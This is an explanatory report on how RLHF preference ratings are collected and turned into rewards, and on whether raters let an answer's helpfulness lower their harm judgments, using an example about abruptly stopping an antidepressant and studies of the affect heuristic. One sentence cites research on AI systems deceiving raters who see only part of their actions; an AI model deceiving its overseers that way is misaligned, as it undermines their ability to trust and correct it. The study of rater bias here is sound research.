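# Whether Human Preference Raters Let Perceived Helpfulness Override Harm Judgments

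## How preference ratings are collected and turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A language model first learns to predict text across a huge collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Much of this further training has relied on a simple task in which a rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, reads a request and two possible answers, then picks the better one overall.

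Developers want assistants that help people and do no harm, but these aims sometimes conflict. An answer can do exactly what the user wanted and also put the user in danger, yet the rater gives a single verdict. Raters may weigh the harm separately, or it may get lost in a general impression that the answer is good. The difference affects what models learn to do, but the verdict alone doesn't show which happened.

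### The rater's task

A user on a prescribed antidepressant might ask how to stop taking it at once. Answer A gives a confident, complete plan. It tells the user to take no more tablets from tonight, and explains what to expect on each of the following days and how to get some sleep in the meantime. Answer B advises the user to taper (lower the dose in steps) with a doctor. Answer A is more satisfying to read and does what the user asked, but B is safer because stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and the illness itself may come back.

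In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the usual reason for having people compare answers instead of writing good ones: judging which of two answers is better is far easier than writing the better one. Comparison is also the fallback when a request has no single correct answer that a program could check.

Two projects set the pattern for collecting preference ratings and turning them into a reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the corresponding work at Anthropic, which produced the HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless").

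OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They read requests from customers or made up by raters, rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether the answer gave harmful advice. Then they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to compare and ranking nine gives 36, so ranking gathers comparisons quickly.

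Anthropic's raters wrote the conversations themselves. At each turn they saw two answers, chose one, and continued from there, making about four comparisons in a typical conversation. The interface also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. But the team discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so rating A vastly better than B counted the same as rating it moderately better.

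### From choices to scores

The choices train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a request and an answer and returns one number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half that a rater picks A. That probability approaches one as A's score rises further above B's.

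The formula can also be used to calculate the score gap from raters' choices. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of A. If 70% of raters choose A, the antidepressant plan, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90% choose A, the gap is about 2.2. Only the gap affects the predicted choices, so scores of 0.85 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 5.85 and 5. This is why Ouyang and colleagues could shift the whole scale so that answers written by their own raters averaged zero.

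A pair that splits raters 70–30 is fairly contested. Two raters picked at random would agree on it 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while the raters who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Anthropic's method collected only one verdict on each pair of answers, from the person holding the conversation, so the reward model has to learn raters' overall tendency from many different pairs. For each recorded choice, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the answer the rater picked. If A scores 0.85 higher than B, the penalty is 0.36 when the rater picks A and 1.20 when the rater picks B. If seven raters in ten pick A, the average penalty is 0.61. A gap of zero would give an average of 0.69 and a gap of 2 would give 0.73, so both fit the raters' choices less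 well. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over tens of thousands of comparisons, and because the reward model is a language model, what it learns from one pair carries over to similar ones. If raters tend to favour complete, confident plans, the reward model will come to score such plans highly on requests that no rater has seen.

Bai and colleagues tested this by comparing predicted with actual choices on held-out data. The predictions of a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely, and those of a model trained on both helpfulness and harm were slightly under-confident. This is good evidence that the scores track what raters choose, at least on conversations like those in the training data, but it doesn't explain why they choose it.

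In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 requests for this step, with no human ratings attached, and added a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Through this training, a gap of 0.85 in favour of A makes the model more likely to write answers like A.

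Lambert stresses that the single reward score reflects helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone and length, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the screen. The reward gap between responses A and B is 0.85 whether all or none of the people who voted for A thought it risky. OpenAI's raters could tick a box for harmful advice, but OpenAI used only their rankings to train the reward model.

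### Human choices in 2025 and 2026

Human choices are no longer the only source of reward. A program can check answers in mathematics and coding, and a language model can grade answers to open-ended requests against written criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats both as standard methods alongside RLHF. Developers can also replace the rater with an AI evaluator, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that the evaluator's biases then distort the training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses requests from HH-RLHF but leaves the raters' choices out of training and takes all its scores from a ready-made reward model.

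Raters still work on leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) includes human-preference data among the materials for the later stage of training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight human choices carry against the newer sources. The mathematics has changed little. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the Bradley–Terry model as the common way to model preference data.

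### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of their raters

A rater's choice means little unless we know what question the rater was answering. Companies seldom release their rating instructions, as Lambert notes, and this is the main reason two 2022 projects are still worth reading closely.

OpenAI defined a helpful answer as one that should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task". A harmless answer should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or the institutions that people's wellbeing depends on. OpenAI's examples of harmless behaviour include not giving bad real-world advice, which covers the antidepressant plan reasonably well.

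Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told raters producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when these conflicted. For the final evaluation of the finished models, they reversed the order because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. Doing the same in training, they explain, would have required hard design decisions, chiefly about when a model should refuse, which they left for later. They worried that a model might start to refuse innocent requests, and noted that different applications can tolerate different levels of risk.

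The published wording is from the final evaluation. It still lets a rater prefer the more helpful answer if that answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside a "high stakes domain". The listed examples of such domains include medical advice. A rater who saw the danger in A should therefore have ranked B higher in the final evaluation. In the training data, the same rater could properly have ranked A higher if A seemed more helpful, without judging it any less harmful.

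OpenAI also asked raters about harm directly. Early in the project, they marked whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped this question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. The team replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or insulted a protected group. OpenAI similarly screened raters for their ability to spot sensitive material, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. A calm, tidy plan for stopping one's medication would probably not provoke such feelings, and a rater who is good at noticing slurs doesn't necessarily know what happens when a patient stops an antidepressant overnight.

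Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Bai and colleagues write that they hoped varied data and the combined judgment of many people would be about as useful for the effort as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Raters judged helpfulness and harm in separate conversations. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harm conversations, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* answer; the other answer counted as the better one in training. The core data and two later rounds together contain about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harm comparisons.

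Each conversation belonged to either the helpfulness task or the harm task, so the procedure did not ask a rater to judge the same two answers on both. A sincere question about stopping an antidepressant would most likely have come up in a helpfulness conversation, where the rater had no harm question to answer. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an independent audit of the dataset, sorted the provocations in the harm conversations into ten groups. These include racist language, theft, drugs, violence and pranks, but not medical advice.

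The helpfulness task also took some account of harm. Its longer guidance told raters that an assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and, on important or sensitive questions, be even humbler and encourage the user to seek expert advice. A rater who followed this guidance exactly would choose B as the more *helpful* answer. It is hard to know how many raters were that careful. The guidance also warned them to distrust web links, yet Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The team had not expected raters to do much fact-checking.

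Even when a rater judges only harm, a comparison shows which of two answers is less harmful, but not how harmful either one is. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed about 4,200 of the conversations that raters had chosen as harmless and found that in 43.7% of them the winning answer was itself harmful and had won only because the other was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. Only 11.8% contained a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of what was wrong with the request, which is what the auditors thought the dataset was for.

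### If raters choose answer A

Suppose seven in ten raters choose A, the plan for stopping the antidepressant at once. They may have underestimated its harm because such a complete and assured plan can feel trustworthy. They could also have seen the danger and thought the help was worth it, never noticed the danger, or put helpfulness first because that was the job. All of these explanations produce the same entry in the data and the same gap of 0.85. Telling them apart requires at least a harm rating, meaning the rater's separate judgment of how harmful answer A is, and some way of finding out whether that rating would have been different had A looked less helpful.

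## Why a rater might choose the more harmful answer

A rater might vote for answer A, the antidepressant plan, for any of four reasons. The plan's appeal may make it seem safer than it is (shared impression), the rater may decide that the help is worth the danger (deliberate trade-off), the rater may miss the danger (unnoticed harm), or the rater may have been told to put helpfulness first (instructed priority). The remedy depends on the reason, since a warning would help a rater who missed the danger but not one who had already weighed it.

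### Four explanations

The idea of a shared impression comes from research on how people judge hazards such as pesticides and nuclear power. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people attach good and bad feelings to their mental images of things, and use those feelings to judge how risky or beneficial the things are. Psychologists call the quick feeling that something is good or bad *affect*, and this shortcut the *affect heuristic*. It takes less effort than listing pros and cons. But because both judgments draw on the same feeling, anything that makes a thing more likeable also makes it seem less risky. A rater who likes answer A's clear steps and its advice on sleep would then see less danger in it. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) calls this "risk as feelings" and contrasts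 it with "risk as analysis".

Finucane and colleagues liken their result to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. Eckes and Jin (2022) list three ways a halo can arise when examiners mark language tests. An examiner may form a general impression that affects every mark, let one striking feature such as neat handwriting dominate, or fail to tell the qualities apart. The shared impression is the first of these. *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models* (Lance, LaPointe and Stewart, 1994) reports that an earlier study found the general-impression version the best account of raters' errors, but suggested that the answer might vary with the setting.

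In a deliberate trade-off, the rater judges the danger accurately but decides that a patient determined to stop tonight is still better off with a plan. People probably make this trade-off differently. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,400 people rated answers from 21 language models. On average, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 and of safety at 81, but their views on safety varied much more (a standard deviation of 25 points, against 14 for helpfulness). Two raters could therefore agree about how dangerous A is and still choose differently.

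*Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall choice. The lower agreement could mean that raters see the same harms but weigh them differently, or that they find a narrow question easier to understand than a broad one.

A rater may also miss the harm, without weighing it against helpfulness or letting a feeling distort their judgment. They may not know that stopping a drug suddenly can cause withdrawal, or they may skim past the instruction to do so. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) explains that when people may hold false beliefs, a few of their choices often fit several different sets of preferences, which makes the choices hard to interpret. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically analyzes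 a related problem, in which raters can observe only part of what an AI system did.

Under instructed priority, the rater may know that A is dangerous and privately prefer B, but pick A because the guidelines rank helpfulness first, as OpenAI's did for its training data. The ranking need not be written down. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that raters have to settle conflicts between broad principles case by case. If they keep favouring "be helpful", helpfulness has become the higher priority in practice. They may favour it because they think the job requires it, or because of their own values, in which case the choice is a deliberate trade-off.

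All four explanations depend on the rater having made some judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters sometimes don't make one. Survey researchers have long known that people with no opinion on a question often answer it anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers add noise to preference data, but if they favour neither side, they pull a 70–30 split towards 50–50, so they can't explain why A was ahead.

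### Why choices alone cannot separate the explanations

Some simple arithmetic shows how a shared impression and a deliberate trade-off can produce the same choices. Let *h* be how much more helpful answer A is than a neutral rival, and *r* how much more harmful, so that the rival scores 0 on both. The rater's impression of A is h − r, and the rater picks A when this is positive. Under a shared impression, the impression also affects the harm rating:

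stated harm = r − w(h − r)

Here *w* is the weight of the impression. If *w* is 0, the rater reports the harm in full, as in a deliberate trade-off. In the table, *r* is 2 and A becomes steadily more helpful. A negative number means the rater calls A *less* harmful than the other answer.

| Helpfulness of A (h) | Impression (h − r) | Overall choice | Stated harm, deliberate trade-off (w = 0) | Stated harm, shared impression (w = 0.5) | Stated harm, shared impression in haste (w = 1) |
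|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Rival | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | A | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | A | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 7 | 5 | A | 2 | −0.5 | −3 |

The rater switches to A once h exceeds 2, whatever the value of w. When w is 0.5, A's stated harm is 3 − 0.5h, so once h exceeds 6, the rater calls A safer than its rival even though A is more harmful. If haste raises w to 1, A's stated harm becomes 4 − h and this threshold drops to 4. If the rater is deliberately trading harm against helpfulness, A's stated harm stays at 2 however helpful A becomes.

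The same holds when raters disagree. A 70–30 vote for A gives a score gap of 0.85. If we treat that gap as the impression and keep r at 2, h is 2.85. Raters making a deliberate trade-off would rate the harm at 2, and raters with a shared impression would rate it at about 1.6, but both groups would choose A 70% of the time.

The choices alone don't reveal whether a rater softened the harm rating. If the rater weighs A's helpfulness against the stated harm instead of the real harm, the result is (1 + w)(h − r), which is positive in exactly the same cases as before. With w at 0.5, 78% would choose A instead of 70%. But nobody knows the true values of h and r in advance, so 78% looks just like an ordinary preference for a slightly more helpful answer.

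A rater can be influenced by a shared impression and still admit that A is more harmful. When w is 0.5, any rater for whom h is between 2 and 6 will choose A and still rate it as more harmful than the other answer. The test for a shared impression is whether the harm rating falls as helpfulness rises.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. It models a person as a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how those wants turn into actions, biases included). Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation can fit *any* set of wants to that behaviour by choosing a suitable planner. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because for any sensible account of someone's wants and biases, there is another about equally simple in which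 the person wants the exact opposite and reliably acts against those wants. The observer therefore needs assumptions beyond the behaviour itself to infer what the person wants.

A separate harm rating may not reflect the harm a preference rater perceives. Finucane and colleagues considered the possibility that people asked only about risk carefully subtract the benefit and report a "net riskiness". A rater who takes "how harmful is this?" to mean "how harmful is this, all things considered?" could produce the same pattern of ratings as a shared impression would, even if feelings had no influence. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the misunderstanding because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, a person who always interprets a question in the same unintended way gives perfectly consistent answers.

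### Why a correlation between ratings proves little

Researchers could collect both ratings and check whether the answers people find helpful also get low harm ratings. This correlation would appear if a rater's overall impression of an answer shaped both ratings, but it would also appear if raters judged both accurately. Good answers may be both safer and more helpful, because an assistant that understands medicine gives advice that is more useful and less likely to hurt anyone.

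Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, raised this objection about ratings of people, since pleasant people may really be better looking on average. They also described a less obvious problem, that a rater's tastes can make two ratings go together even when neither judgment influences the other. A football player might like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student likes wit and admires a lean build. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likeability and looks will go together. Similarly, one rater might find cautious answers both more helpful and safer, while another prefers blunt answers on both counts because vague advice seems risky.

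In PRISM, participants rated their top-scoring answer in each conversation on seven qualities, including helpfulness and safety. When Chen and colleagues averaged these ratings for each of the 21 language models, the qualities correlated at 0.92 on average. A halo could explain this, but some models are better than others overall, and averaging over many people removes much of the variation that would distinguish the qualities. Participants also rated only answers they had already put first. Chen and colleagues leave the cause open. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a review of research on raters, found real and illusory halo so hard to separate that it proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

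Asking the raters doesn't settle the matter either. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that their liking for a lecturer had affected their ratings of his looks and accent, although the experiment showed that it had.

### Four tests

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to vary something and see how the harm rating and the overall choice change. The table lists each explanation's predictions for a harmful answer that raters currently choose.

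| Test | Shared impression | Deliberate trade-off | Unnoticed harm | Instructed priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise helpfulness at fixed harm | Harm rating falls | Harm rating stays the same | Harm rating stays low | Harm rating stays the same |
| Cut the time | Harm rating falls further | Little change in harm rating | Harm rating falls if the harm takes time to spot | Little change in harm rating |
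| Ask different people about each quality | Link between the two ratings weakens | No change | Harm rating may rise, as people now look for harm | No change |
| Point the harm out | Harm rating rises; choice may stay the same | Neither changes | Harm rating jumps; choice may switch | Neither changes |

If making an answer more helpful lowers its harm rating, this is spillover: information about one quality has altered the rating of another. Testing for it is difficult because the harm itself has to stay fixed. A researcher could improve answer A's layout or add tips on sleep without changing the dangerous instruction, but if the request is for help making a weapon, anything that makes the answer more useful also makes it more dangerous. Even answer A becomes riskier in one sense as it improves, because more patients may follow it. A careful rater might therefore raise its harm rating, so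 a fall would be more convincing evidence that a shared impression is affecting both ratings.

If a shared impression shapes both ratings, cutting the time should push the harm ratings of liked and disliked answers further apart. Raising w from 0.5 to 1 lowers the stated harm of answer A, with h at 5, from 0.5 to −1, so a rater who thought A slightly more harmful than its rival now thinks it safer. For an unappealing answer with h at 1, stated harm rises from 2.5 to 3. If raters are instead failing to notice harm, haste should only lower harm ratings, because people in a hurry miss more. Time pressure also helps with the "net riskiness" problem. Subtracting benefit from risk takes thought, so haste should weaken the pattern if raters are doing it deliberately. Finucane and colleagues chose time pressure for their first experiment to test this.

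If one group rates helpfulness and another rates harm, one person's private liking for an answer can't affect both ratings. But the harm raters still read the whole answer, so anything that *everyone* likes about it can still lower their ratings. To prevent this, the researcher would have to hide the appealing part. Nisbett and Wilson did so in a check on their experiment, which used two filmed interviews with a lecturer who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. They showed the films without sound to a separate group, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. Hiding the appealing part of a written answer is much harder, because the same sentence can be both helpful and dangerous.

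A researcher can also add a note saying that stopping this drug suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. A rater who had missed the harm should now rate it 2 instead of 0, and should switch to the rival if h is below 2. If h is higher, the rater will still choose A, but now as a deliberate trade-off. If a shared impression shaped the ratings, the note may lead the rater to consider the harm on its own, which would lower w and bring the harm rating back towards 2. The overall choice needn't change, because it already depended on h − r. This prediction is less certain than the others, since a vivid warning could also worsen the rater's impression of the answer.

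None of these tests clearly shows whether a rater made a deliberate trade-off or followed an instructed priority. To find out, the researcher would have to withdraw the instruction and ask raters to use their own judgment. Raters who had only been following the instruction might then switch to B, while those who thought the help was worth the danger would stay with A.

### When the choice is a mistake

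A rater who deliberately accepts some harm may or may not have done something wrong, depending on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may act as an *extension* of the designers, making the judgments the designers would make if they had time. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have *authority* to decide how a system should behave, like a small legislature drawn from the public.

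Coyne classifies OpenAI's InstructGPT work as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened prospective raters partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. Under extension, a rater's deliberate trade-off is a mistake if the designers would have weighed help against harm differently. A rater who chose B for OpenAI's training data, believing that A's danger outweighed its greater helpfulness, would have been sensible but wrong by this standard.

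Coyne gives Anthropic's early work, which let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, as one example of using ratings as evidence. If a rater saw that answer A was dangerous and chose it anyway, the vote is misleading evidence of whether A is dangerous. A developer who reads it that way makes the error, since the rater answered the question as asked. The same vote is useful evidence of what a community prefers, provided that the raters resemble the community.

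If raters have authority, a deliberate trade-off is legitimate even when the designers dislike it. But Coyne argues that no single rater has this authority. Only a group can have it, and only if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by it. Contractors picked for agreeing with the company's researchers don't qualify, which is why Coyne considers any mixture of extension and authority inconsistent.

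A rater who misses a harm makes an error if the developer wants facts from raters, and usually also if the rater is standing in for the designers. It is less clear whether this is an error when the raters' judgments are supposed to carry authority of their own. Coyne mentions the view that jury verdicts bind us partly because juries are randomly chosen and partly because they tend to find the truth. A group of raters who never learned of the withdrawal symptoms could claim authority only from being randomly chosen.

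In the arithmetic above, the shared impression leads to the same choice as a deliberate trade-off, and only the harm rating is wrong. That error would not affect a developer who trains on choices alone, but a developer who trains a separate safety model on the harm ratings would get harm scores that are too low for the harmful answers people find most appealing. Real impressions may also give harm less weight than the rater would on reflection, and then the choice is wrong as well.

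Coyne recommends splitting the task and giving each part to suitable raters. Whether advice about a medicine is correct is a matter of fact, so developers should ask people who know about medicines. A pharmacist could say how dangerous answer A is, but knowing about drugs doesn't settle how much danger a patient should accept in return for help. Coyne leaves that question open and says developers must again decide whether to settle it by extension, evidence or authority.

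Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, argue that a rater, like a judge, has legitimate discretion when principles conflict, but that choosing against every relevant principle is arbitrary. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare answers under each of 21 principles, using pairs from the harm part of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. When they agreed, raters still chose against them 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Those choices are hard to explain as deliberate trade-offs, because none of the principles favoured the answer the rater picked. Some of these disagreements may be GPT-4o's mistakes rather than the raters'.

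Buyl and colleagues also used the raters' choices in PKU-SafeRLHF to infer how they ranked the principles. The ranking implied by overall choices differed from the one implied by helpfulness judgments on 25.6% of pairs of principles, and from the one implied by safety judgments on 32.1%. Overall choices were thus somewhat closer to helpfulness judgments, but each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, any of the four explanations could account for it.

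## Experiments on risk and benefit judgments, with and without time pressure

Psychologists have run three of the four tests for a shared impression, using hazards such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power. They put people under time pressure, asked one group about risk and another about benefit, and praised a hazard's benefits to see whether its risk rating fell. The results show whether a perceived benefit can lower a risk rating, and roughly by how much. They can't explain why a rater would pick the antidepressant plan, because participants didn't choose between two answers.

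### Why risky things seem less useful

People who rate lists of real activities and technologies judge many of them to be high in risk and low in benefit. They tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky. Yet few existing activities should combine high risk with low benefit, because societies tend to ban things that are both useless and dangerous. Since very useful activities may be either dangerous or safe, risk and benefit should rise together at least a little among the activities that remain.

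Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit in two ways and found it both times. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it tended to do the reverse. Alhakami and Slovic concluded that people confound risk and benefit. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people to rate 24 activities, some of them connected with newer worries such as global warming and fake news, and still found a very strong inverse relationship in the individual ratings.

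A link between how much people like something and how they judge its risks and benefits doesn't show that the liking came first. Someone may dislike pesticides because they have already concluded that pesticides are dangerous and do little good. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, which deals with climate change, notes that much research on affect assumes that feelings drive risk judgments and not the other way round.

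Another possible explanation is that people who have just called something risky mark down its benefits to look consistent. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) asked 575 Swedes aged 19 to 35 to rate 64 activities, from reading a book to taking ecstasy. One group rated only risk, another rated only benefit, and a third rated both. The first two groups had no rating of the other quality to be consistent with. The average risk and benefit ratings of the activities still correlated at −0.86 across those two groups, compared with −0.85 when the same people rated both.

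So the link doesn't come from people matching their second answer to their first. If a single impression shaped both of a person's answers, the link should have weakened when one group rated risk and another rated benefit. It didn't, but the comparison was not very sensitive. Averaging over nearly 200 people cancels out individual likes and dislikes and leaves the ones most people share, such as disapproval of cocaine, which affect both groups alike.

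The participants' judgments may also have been accurate. In a second study with almost the same list of activities, people rated cocaine, smoking and shoplifting among the riskiest and reading, resting and drinking water among the safest. A person can judge water to be both safe and beneficial without being biased. In the first study, the correlation was only −0.35 for recreational activities, many of which offer little obvious risk or benefit, compared with −0.92 for health.

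Averaging across participants also makes the link between risk and benefit judgments look stronger than it is within individuals. Among participants who rated both, the typical person's own ratings correlated at −0.50, with wide variation between people. Skagerlund and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about individuals from the group figures. A preference rater's harm ratings depend on that person's own judgment, so the individual correlation is more relevant here than the group one.

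### Rating hazards against a clock

Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues reasoned that people with less time to think would rely more on their feelings, so their risk and benefit ratings would be more strongly inversely related. They asked 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia to rate 23 items, such as cars, chemical plants and solar power, on seven-point scales for risk and benefit to Australian society. The students rated every item on one scale, then rated them all on the other in a new random order.

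For 28 of the students, a clock at the bottom of the screen ran down from green to red in 5.2 seconds. When it ran out, a yellow sign told them to click at once, and the computer beeped until they did. The other 26 had no clock and could take as long as they wanted. The experiment produced three kinds of correlation between risk and benefit ratings:

| How the correlation is calculated | With the clock | Without the clock |
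|---|---|---|
| Across people, one hazard at a time (mean of 23 hazards) | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| Across hazards, one person at a time (mean of all participants) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across hazards, using each group's average ratings | −0.69 | −0.62 |

The lower two rows leave out cigarettes and solar power, because their extreme ratings had a large influence on the group correlations.

The largest change, shown in the top row, was for alcoholic drinks. Without time pressure, students' ratings of the drinks' benefits and risks were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). Under time pressure, the correlation was −0.71, so students who saw more benefit tended to see less risk. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 hazards, though the difference was statistically significant for only five. The 23 results are also not fully independent, since they all come from the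 same 54 students. Still, time pressure usually makes ratings noisier, which should weaken correlations, but most of these became stronger.

The middle row is closer to the situation of a preference rater, who judges many answers in turn, but the evidence there is weak. The difference between −0.45 and −0.33 had a p-value of 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On a two-tailed test, the p-value would be about 0.1, above the usual threshold for significance.

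The time limit was also not very strict. The students under time pressure spent about 101 seconds on their 23 risk ratings, or 4.4 seconds per rating, and the others spent about 127 seconds, or 5.5 seconds per rating, so both groups were judging quickly. A stricter limit might have produced a larger difference between the groups, or only more careless answers.

Time pressure didn't weaken the link between risk and benefit judgments. This counts against the idea that people deliberately judge "net riskiness", but only if they subtract benefit from risk on the spot. A student who decided years ago that nuclear power isn't worth the danger can report that judgment in four seconds.

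There is less evidence that time pressure pushed the risk ratings of liked and disliked hazards apart. Students under time pressure rated the risk of cigarettes at 6.22 on average, compared with 6.33 without it, and the risk of solar power at 1.68, compared with 1.55. The two averages were slightly closer together under time pressure, although both were already near the ends of the scale and had little room to move further apart.

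Finucane and colleagues noticed that many of their correlations without time pressure were weaker than those in Alhakami and Slovic's study. They suggest that the earlier participants, who worked quickly through the ratings as part of a longer experiment, may have felt hurried even without a deadline. This is only a guess, because the two studies also drew participants from different countries, the United States and Australia. If it is right, a long queue of items could affect raters in much the same way as a deadline.

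### Haste and reflection in later studies

A later experiment on time pressure and feelings found no such strengthening. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues studied the affect gap. When people choose between medicines with unpleasant side effects, they tend to pay less attention to how likely each side effect is than they would to how likely they were to lose money. The gap is named for affect, or feeling, because side effects stir up stronger feelings than modest financial losses do.

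The 153 participants, all students in Belgium, first said how much extra they would pay for a medicine that spared them a particular side effect. A student who would pay €40 to avoid insomnia might later consider a medicine with a 10% chance of causing insomnia and, in a separate block of choices, a gamble with a 10% chance of losing €40. The two blocks were therefore matched for each student. About half the students were told to choose as fast as possible, and the rest were told to take their time. At the end, everyone rated how upset each outcome would make them.

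Philips and colleagues then worked out which of two rules best fitted each student's choices. One rule multiplies each loss by its probability and picks the option with the smaller expected loss. The other, which they call the affect heuristic, ignores the probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome feels least bad. The first rule fitted most students' choices about money. The affect heuristic fitted most students' choices about medicines, with similar shares among hurried students (61%) and the others (62%), although the instruction to hurry cut the median time per choice from 4.8 seconds to 3.0. On one other measure, aversion to risk, haste slightly *narrowed* the gap between medicines and money.

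This result weakens the general reasoning behind the experiment with the clock, that people with less time to analyse fall back on their feelings. It isn't a failed replication, because ignoring a probability differs from letting a benefit lower a risk rating. Philips and colleagues suggest that people may ignore probabilities because they want to avoid regret or because an upsetting outcome draws their attention, and more time wouldn't necessarily help with either. They also point out that telling people to be quick may not put enough pressure on them, since the hurried students reported no more stress than the others.

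Researchers can also compare people who tend to reflect with people who don't. In their second study, Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 university students the list of 64 activities and a set of mental tests. One was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions that each tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who did better on this test showed a weaker inverse link between risk and benefit (the correlation was 0.44, or 0.32 after controlling for general intelligence). This fits the idea that reflection limits the influence of feelings. But the researchers advise caution, and the 0.32 correlation was barely significant (p = 0.043) in a small sample in which they had tested eight different abilities.

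A much larger survey found the opposite. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 Swedes about five technologies, including vaccination, pesticides and food additives, and measured how much each person enjoyed effortful thinking. Among the 635 people who enjoyed it most, ratings of harm and benefit to humans were negatively correlated, between −0.39 and −0.60 depending on the technology. Among the 500 who enjoyed it least, the correlations were positive, between 0.34 and 0.44. Sleboda and Lagerkvist had expected the inverse link to be weaker among people who enjoyed thinking.

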